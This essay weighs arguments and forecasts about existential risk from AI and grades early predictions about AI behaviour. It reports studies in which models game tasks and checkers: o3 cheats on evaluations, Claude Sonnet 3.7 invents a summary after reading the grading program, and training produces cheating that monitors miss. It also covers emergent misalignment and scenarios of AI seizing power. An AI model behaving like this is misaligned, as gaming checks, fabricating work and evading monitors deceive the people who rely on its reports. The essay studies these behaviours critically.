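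No argument about physics can provide unlimited reassurance either, because nobody is reliable enough on any subject to justify a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the physicists' analysis of black holes at the collider, spoke of probabilities that low.

The usual objection is that tiny probabilities could then justify anything. In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You don't believe it, but if the stranger keeps raising the reward, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the promise is true eventually seems to make handing over the wallet a good bet.

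Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that their argument would forbid people to drop a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer when nobody can describe a mechanism, but it is less helpful when somebody has described a very improbable one.

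Price replies more simply that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Price describes the claims correctly, and the readers in the earlier example got 28 and 6 percent. The objection is therefore strongest against people who concede that the risk is one in a billion but still want to make it everyone's top priority because so many future lives are at stake.

A low threshold also applies to the dangers of precaution. If a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is enough to justify halting AI, then a one-in-a-million chance that a halt would leave people defenseless against some future plague is a reason not to halt. People who want to act on very small probabilities have to estimate them both for acting and for not acting, which usually no one can do. The stakes argument is much stronger for cheap, reversible measures, such as research and monitoring, because they are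 unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves.

### Easy calls and six premises

Yudkowsky and Soares aim for near certainty. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they treat the lethality of advanced AI as an easy call and its date as a hard one. Both kinds of call can concern the same thing. For example, anyone can predict that a stick in a river will go downstream, but nobody can say where it will be by Tuesday.

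The downstream prediction is easy because gravity produces the same outcome whatever the details are. Szilard's easy call was that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and this didn't depend on when anyone would build a reactor. The lethality of AI is an easy call only if something pushes almost every smarter-than-human system toward killing people, whatever its training and whatever precautions its makers take. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this elsewhere, and their case depends on those arguments, because the comparison with Szilard only shows that a person can know what is coming without knowing the date.

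Their practical advice can be justified with much less certainty than they have. They say that people have to be able to act without knowing the date, and that humanity should react soon. A reader who gives their argument only a 10 percent chance of being sound could still agree that some reaction is overdue. More drastic precautions would need a higher probability to justify them.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes the uncertainty easier to see by breaking the case into six premises about the world by 2070. It gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

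| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65 percent | Feasibility and timing |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 percent | Human behavior |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than attractive versions that will | 40 percent | Feasibility and AI behavior |
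| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | AI and human behavior |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | AI and human behavior |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | Mostly a value judgment |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen above 10 percent.

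The table shows that a story like Szilard's can make only a limited contribution. Szilard foresaw that people could build something, so his success is most relevant to the first premise. Even if his success made someone completely certain of that premise, Carlsmith's original figure would rise only from about 5 to 8 percent, because the other five premises would be as uncertain as before.

Carlsmith's low and high guesses for each premise give totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and the central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on Carlsmith's mood. Carlsmith also doubts the estimates because most of Carlsmith's friends and colleagues already worry about AI, and suspects that detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. Carlsmith says the numbers account for both doubts only hazily. The second doubt is a guess about how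 often such visions come true, so a reader who puts that rate at one in fifty should probably adjust further than Carlsmith did.

Others think Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report should examine how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how a catastrophe might happen. It adds that Nate Soares has a similar concern. A long chain of premises tends to produce a low probability, whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to safety. If humanity has to get six things right and has a 90 percent chance with each, its chance of getting them all right is only 53 percent.

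Carlsmith anticipated some of this. The report says that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false, so the product is a minimum, and it includes a three-premise version that also gives about 5 percent. The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. The premises are useful mainly because they let critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone who finds only the fifth premise implausible can lower its probability from 40 percent to 4, which reduces the total to half a percent.

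### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all such totals. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that forecasters can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, as car insurers do; by deducing it from a reliable model; or by offering their own judgment and asking people to trust it.

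In their view, counting fails because no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI, and deduction fails because nobody has a good theory of technological progress or of how societies will govern AI. Asteroids are different, they argue, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

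That leaves judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, and few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that we cannot use forecasters' ordinary records to decide whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, one of whom always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by at most one percentage point.

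Let *ε* be the 1 percent floor. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference between the two forecasters' scores is about *ε²*, or one ten-thousandth. Individual scores vary far more than that by chance, with a variance of about 0.1. The random error in an average of *N* scores shrinks in proportion to *1/√N*, so it falls below *ε²* only when *N* is around *1/ε⁴*, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier scoring rule, it takes about a trillion forecasts.

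This is a strong objection to anyone who says "trust this forecaster's 1 percent". It applies much less to the dispute between Carlsmith's 5 percent and someone else's 95, because a forecaster who keeps giving 95 percent to things that happen one time in twenty will soon have a terrible record. For disagreements that large, the main difficulty is knowing whether skill at predicting elections or benchmark scores carries over to predicting extinction.

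Price's deepest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about who bears the burden of proof. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that emergency rooms treat many healthy people to miss very few heart attacks, while courts let some guilty people go to convict very few innocent ones. Price treats AI risk as an emergency room would. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the court. They say a state should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

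How strong an argument for AI risk needs to be depends on the policy it supports. Even a shaky 5 percent estimate is enough to justify funding safety research, just as a small chance of heart disease can justify a scan. Banning a technology that millions of people want to use requires a stronger case, as a criminal conviction does, so supporters of a ban need to give the public a better explanation than a probability estimate that shifts with the estimator's mood.

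Narayanan and Kapoor are less persuasive when they add that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. As a commenter on their essay asked, how can they know this if nobody can estimate that risk? They more cautiously propose that governments choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter accepted this but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, too.

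Kapoor and Narayanan develop that proposal with Rishi Bommasani in their latest essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will limit how fast it affects society. They want a broad set of defenses, with more emphasis on making society resilient and less on making AI behave as intended.

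They also take seriously the common conceptual argument that AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own progress. They plan to test it by having AI agents attempt open-ended research repeatedly as models improve. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. One round of rejections is weak evidence about later models, but repeating the test will show whether they are getting closer to producing acceptable papers. This is a reasonable way to treat a conceptual argument of unknown reliability. People need only agree that the argument is worth testing, and they can do that without estimating a probability of doom.

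### From what people can build to what it will do

If conceptual reasoning has a good record on feasibility, that is a reason to trust it about AI behavior only if it works for the same reasons in both cases. A person can show that a machine is feasible by finding one design that would work, but showing how AI will behave requires knowing something about the systems that developers will actually train, and most of that is not in any general theory.

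The philosopher David Thorstad shows where the gap lies. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He finds three claims in it that people tend to run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
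3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So the second claim does not follow from the first. The third does not follow from the second either, since most people want some money and influence but very few want to rule the world.

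The first claim resembles Szilard's conditional because it follows from what goals and resources are, without any experiment. The second and third are more like his hope that a suitable element existed. They may be true, but showing that requires facts about actual AI systems.

People who worry about AI can answer that Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because of values that a machine might not have. They think the danger is that nobody knows how to instill such values reliably. Simple systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. One agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

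Thorstad replies that this agent was very simple, and that language models understand far more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can recognize the right answer, which some older arguments assumed would be difficult. But a system can describe a value correctly without acting on it, so the refusal is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad acknowledges that a system aiming to disempower people would have no reason to say so.

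Nielsen's essay suggests a more general reason for caution. He thinks pure thought works best where people already have very accurate theories, and can't replace observation where the outcome depends on accidents of history. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human bodies use DNA, because evolution might have taken another path. A trained AI also has a history, made up of its data, rewards and makers' choices. Rockets and chain reactions depend much less on such details, which is a reason to expect reasoning about them to succeed more often.

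Some people try to fill the gap with an analogy. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith compares the effort to build advanced AI to creating "something akin to a second advanced species". Narayanan and Kapoor reject that comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and liken AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting like a separate species. The choice of analogy largely determines the prediction, because only the comparison to a species implies that AI will compete with humans.

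Carlsmith's original report mentions the popular argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and calls it far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape many aspects of the AI systems they build.

The best way to close the gap is to test the premises about behavior on real systems, and people who worry about AI are increasingly trying to do so. The careers organization 80,000 Hours says that its 2022 article made a mostly theoretical case for the danger of power-seeking AI. Its replacement also uses recent evidence suggesting that AI systems might develop unwanted goals, undermine people to achieve them and avoid detection. Critics can dispute what those experiments show, but they can also repeat them, which they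 couldn't do with a thought experiment. Researchers can also use the evidence to score some of the predictions AI theorists made about behavior before such systems existed.

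## How AI theorists' own early predictions have turned out

People were predicting how intelligent machines would behave decades before anyone could build one, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check. They are a closer reference class for arguments about AI risk than predictions about rockets or reactors. They concern the same subject, some come from the same people, and many are about behavior, on which the cases of Szilard and Tsiolkovsky offer little evidence. However, the theorists were mostly worried about machines far more capable than people, while most published tests used models from 2025 or earlier. A prediction about superintelligence could look right on a weaker system and fail later, or the reverse.

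### Winning on points

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener also described a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum output until the unsold bottles bankrupt its owner. He compared such machines to magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally, as in the story of a man who wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

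AI researchers now call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*, meaning that a system scores highly by doing something its makers or users didn't intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for it in eight settings. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarize an article whose file is empty, and the program that checks its work checks only the format of the answer. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and made up a summary.

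Wiener's reasoning also seems to have been right. He thought that a learning machine gets better at whatever its score measures, which implies that more training toward a score should produce more gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, before and after developers used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards outputs that score well, to improve their reasoning. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks, which probably resemble the training most closely, and 43 percent on the others. Part of the increase may only reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. But *SpecBench* (2026), a study of long coding tasks, also found that the gap between models' scores and their real performance widened as they took more steps.

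Wiener's prediction was a small step from what was already known. He knew of checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and everyone knew the fairy tales. But the prediction contradicted a common opinion of the time, that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it.

How often models do this is much less clear. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks, more than 43 times as often on another set, and in every run of one task. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring program. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated in the tests that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes, but *SpecBench* reports that its cheating rate was 84 percent on Kernel-Bench tasks.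 *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that a model's behavior in one setting doesn't predict its behavior in another.

Wiener's prediction was right about what such machines can do, but whether they usually do it depends on the setting. The disaster he described hasn't followed. METR called the cheating it saw relatively benign because it was easy to notice and the model described its methods openly.

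### Knowing what people want

Yudkowsky's best-known version of the literal wish is about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a chosen outcome happen. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone in a wheelchair tries to rescue their mother from a burning building by setting the device to maximize her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argued that people could go on adding exceptions forever, and that a wish-granter is safe only if it shares all the values behind the wish.

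Yudkowsky was right that patches against cheating by AI models leave gaps, but some patches help a good deal. METR took a task on which o3 often cheated and added instructions to solve it the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. Its researchers ran each version 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced gaming substantially but didn't end it. Researchers have also found that training models not to cheat can teach them to cheat in ways that monitors miss.

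Critics think the same essay contains a failed prediction. Language models clearly know a lot about what people value, and these critics say Yudkowsky and MIRI expected this to be very hard for machines to learn. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note denying that the essay made such a prediction. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI and that the essay is about how much information human values contain. The amount matters because developers would have to get a machine to *want* all of it, however well the machine understood it. The title of a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", supports him.

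There is also evidence on the other side. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to the subject, retells the story of the burning building to explain what an advanced AI would be like. It warns that a mind that didn't evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do", which most readers would take as a prediction about knowledge.

METR's results fit the version that Yudkowsky defends. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Ignorance could explain older cases, such as an AI that exploited the scoring of a boat-racing game called CoastRunners without any idea of what a race is, but it can't easily explain o3's plan. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its cheating did match the user's intentions, and METR allows that models may treat a test as a game in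 which tricks are fair.

Part of this dispute is about how much it helps that a machine can understand human values. If a language model can judge outcomes about as well as a sensible person, developers could use its judgments to train another system. They would then not have to write human values down, which was one of the difficulties people used to worry about. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that a good judge outside a system doesn't give the system good motives, and that the system might instead learn to influence the judge, for instance by drugging the person who presses the reward button.

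The prediction that advanced AI wouldn't understand human values was wrong, but so far, at least for some models, understanding hasn't been enough. The 2007 essay is compatible with both that prediction and the prediction that understanding wouldn't be enough, so it is a poor example of either a correct or a failed prediction.

### Garfinkel's list of errors

The clearest misses come from a list by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he collected predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. Garfinkel thought too many people were adopting Yudkowsky's near certainty of doom out of respect for him.

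In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he considered deliberate misuse virtually certain. Nobody has built even the molecular assemblers that Drexler described. In 2001 Yudkowsky's small institute expected to build an AI more capable than humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

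One defender objected that Yudkowsky was very young when he held these opinions and has since publicly disowned them, and that the institute had called its date "only a guess". Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast still mattered because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's present one. Each time, Yudkowsky predicted that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone, and he organized his working life around the prediction. The similarity makes the early forecast more relevant than an ordinary youthful mistake, but someone can learn a lot about forecasting in twenty years. The nanotechnology forecast and the institute's date were also wrong mainly about timing, so they are weaker evidence against his claims about how AI will behave.

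Garfinkel's third example is sudden self-improvement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team with a few deep insights writes a program smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated knowledge. Developers have since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, so Yudkowsky was wrong about the basement. Hanson also misjudged Cyc, a project that he had praised and that Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

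The idea that AI would speed up its own development has done better. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and already substantially accelerating work on its next models. It is still unclear whether this will end in a sudden jump. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The project's own follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

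### What a cherry-picked list can show

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would surely look better. Someone replying to his link to the essay on LessWrong reasonably asked why he hadn't chosen them more fairly. He answered that a one-sided list is acceptable when the person is already highly respected and often draws attention to their own successes. Such a list can correct the impression that Yudkowsky has a spotless record, but it can't show how often he is wrong. Another critic claimed they could write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement in which this debate took place. If so, Garfinkel's list is weak evidence about Yudkowsky in particular.

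Garfinkel later explained that he had originally meant to make the stronger claim that his examples were the main beliefs about technology that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. That would have been a much better selection rule, because a career has only a few stages and a critic who covers them all cannot leave out the successes. But he found the category vague, and he had used the first examples that came to mind. He didn't want to spend time checking them thoroughly, so he dropped the claim and labeled the list cherry-picked.

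The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that listing a thinker's errors was a bad way to judge them. He argued that most people without such a list have never made big claims, and that a mixed record "is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He thought it more telling that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That is weak evidence, since they may have moved out of deference to him, which was Garfinkel's worry. But Ngo is right that people can avoid such a list by never making big claims, so the method penalizes those who make predictions.

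Garfinkel answered that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is, and may have been first because they were too confident. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident but thought this mattered less than whether he had found the right considerations. If Yudkowsky is 90 percent confident of something when he should be 45 percent confident, for example, correcting this will rarely change which research a funder should support.

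Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, using a figure for Yudkowsky's views that he had heard only second-hand. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99 percent, preventing an extinction-level plague matters in only one possible future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is 50 percent, it matters in half of them, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Whether Yudkowsky is well calibrated therefore matters a great deal to anyone dividing money between the two dangers.

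### A result that surprised researchers

A list of predictions also leaves out whatever nobody predicted. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models further on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered it by accident.

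Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, because people often say afterward that they saw a result coming. The list included the actual results, which these researchers rated as very surprising.

A theorist could point out that people had always warned that training would have unintended effects, but almost any strange result would confirm a warning that broad. The more specific theory predicts that an AI will do whatever helps it achieve its goals, and it's hard to see what goal a model would advance by telling a stranger that humans deserve to be enslaved.

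The effect may not require harmful training data. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless examples, one set expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones. Researchers asked each model eight questions 150 times and had another model judge the answers. After the aesthetic training, 54 of the 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) were misaligned, compared with 4.5 percent after the scatological training. An earlier study found about 4 percent after training on deliberately misaligned code.

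*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is also more fragile than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this depended on the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. If a detail like that can determine the result, it isn't surprising that nobody derived the effect from general principles.

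### Amodei's objection and Mowshowitz's reply

Amodei says that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. He is responding to the argument that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In the version he describes, a model learns during training that power is useful, then applies that lesson in the real world. Amodei thinks pessimists mistake this vague argument for proof.

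His main example is an assumption he finds hidden in the argument, that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these rather than give the model a new goal.

He supports this with an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterward it behaved destructively in other ways too. Amodei interprets this as Claude having concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the environments. A theory in which models simply pursue rewards predicts the cheating, but doesn't obviously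 explain why permission to cheat should improve a model's behavior elsewhere.

Amodei rejects the claim that first principles show disaster to be inevitable, or even probable, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He expects models to develop many strange behaviors for many reasons, and thinks some of these could be persistent and destructive. That worries him even without a specific theory of why AI would seek power.

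In a reply titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the single-goal description a strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says theorists use the example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky says one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous.

This is a good answer about the number of goals, but Amodei also doubts that models pursue their goals as relentlessly as the argument requires. Mowshowitz replies that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations. He expects it to fade as AI becomes more capable, as he thinks it does when people master a field. That is also conceptual reasoning about systems nobody has built, and the analogy with human experts is weak support for it.

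If the personas of present models reveal little about superintelligence, their reward hacking may reveal little too, which would make the apparently successful predictions less informative about it. Mowshowitz could fairly reply that reward hacking is different because it has increased with reinforcement learning and should therefore get worse, but this reply relies on a measured trend as well as on theory.

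Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who complains that Amodei never specifies which critics he means. Amodei says practice has diverged from the theory, and Mowshowitz says the theory was never that simple. Readers can't check either claim without knowing which texts contain the theory.

### What a fair tally would need

Nobody seems to have scored the theorists' predictions about AI behavior from a fixed list of texts. The closest efforts scored other kinds of predictions. The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. The rate counts every forecast, but the report graded itself, and each forecast covered only the following twelve months.

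*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The scorecard's author admits that concrete predictions are the easiest to score, which biases the total. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses a better method, because it analyzes survey forecasts collected before anyone knew the answers. But those forecasts concern what AI can do, not whether it will do what people want.

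The theorists' results would depend heavily on the scoring rules. The table shows how two judges might score six of the predictions above in good faith.

| Prediction | Sympathetic judge | Hostile judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will satisfy the letter of a goal and miss its purpose | Right | Right |
| Adding exceptions to a goal won't make it safe | Right | Wrong, because instructions can reduce gaming substantially |
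| Machines will understand what people want without acting on it | Right | Wrong, because theorists expected them not to understand |
| Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet will exist by 2010 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky's institute will build superhuman AI by 2020 | Wrong | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power will set off an intelligence explosion | Untested, because the explosion could still come | Wrong, because AI has needed vast computing power |

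The sympathetic judge counts three hits in five scorable predictions (60 percent), and the hostile judge counts one in six (17 percent). Neither figure is a true hit rate, because the six predictions were chosen because they are well-known successes or errors.

A fair tally would need a fixed list of texts, such as every widely cited work from before 2015 on the behavior of advanced AI. The list would probably include Wiener's article, both sides of the 2008 debate, and early design documents such as Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which analyzes how AI and human psychology are likely to differ. It should also include work by skeptics, since their predictions that machines would simply obey are just as testable.

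People who don't follow AI could then extract the predictions, so that nobody leaves out an embarrassing one. Worried and skeptical researchers would have to agree on what each prediction meant, which observation would count against it, and whether it applies to present systems or only to superhuman ones. Judges from both camps could then score the predictions. They should also list important behaviors that none of the texts predicted, such as emergent misalignment, because a theory can get most of its predictions right and still miss the most important behaviors.

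The hardest part would be agreeing on what the old texts meant, now that everyone knows how present models behave. Researchers could avoid that problem for the next round by writing down today's disagreements in the same form. They could start with Mowshowitz's expectation that personas will fall away as models improve, if he and Amodei could agree on how to measure it.
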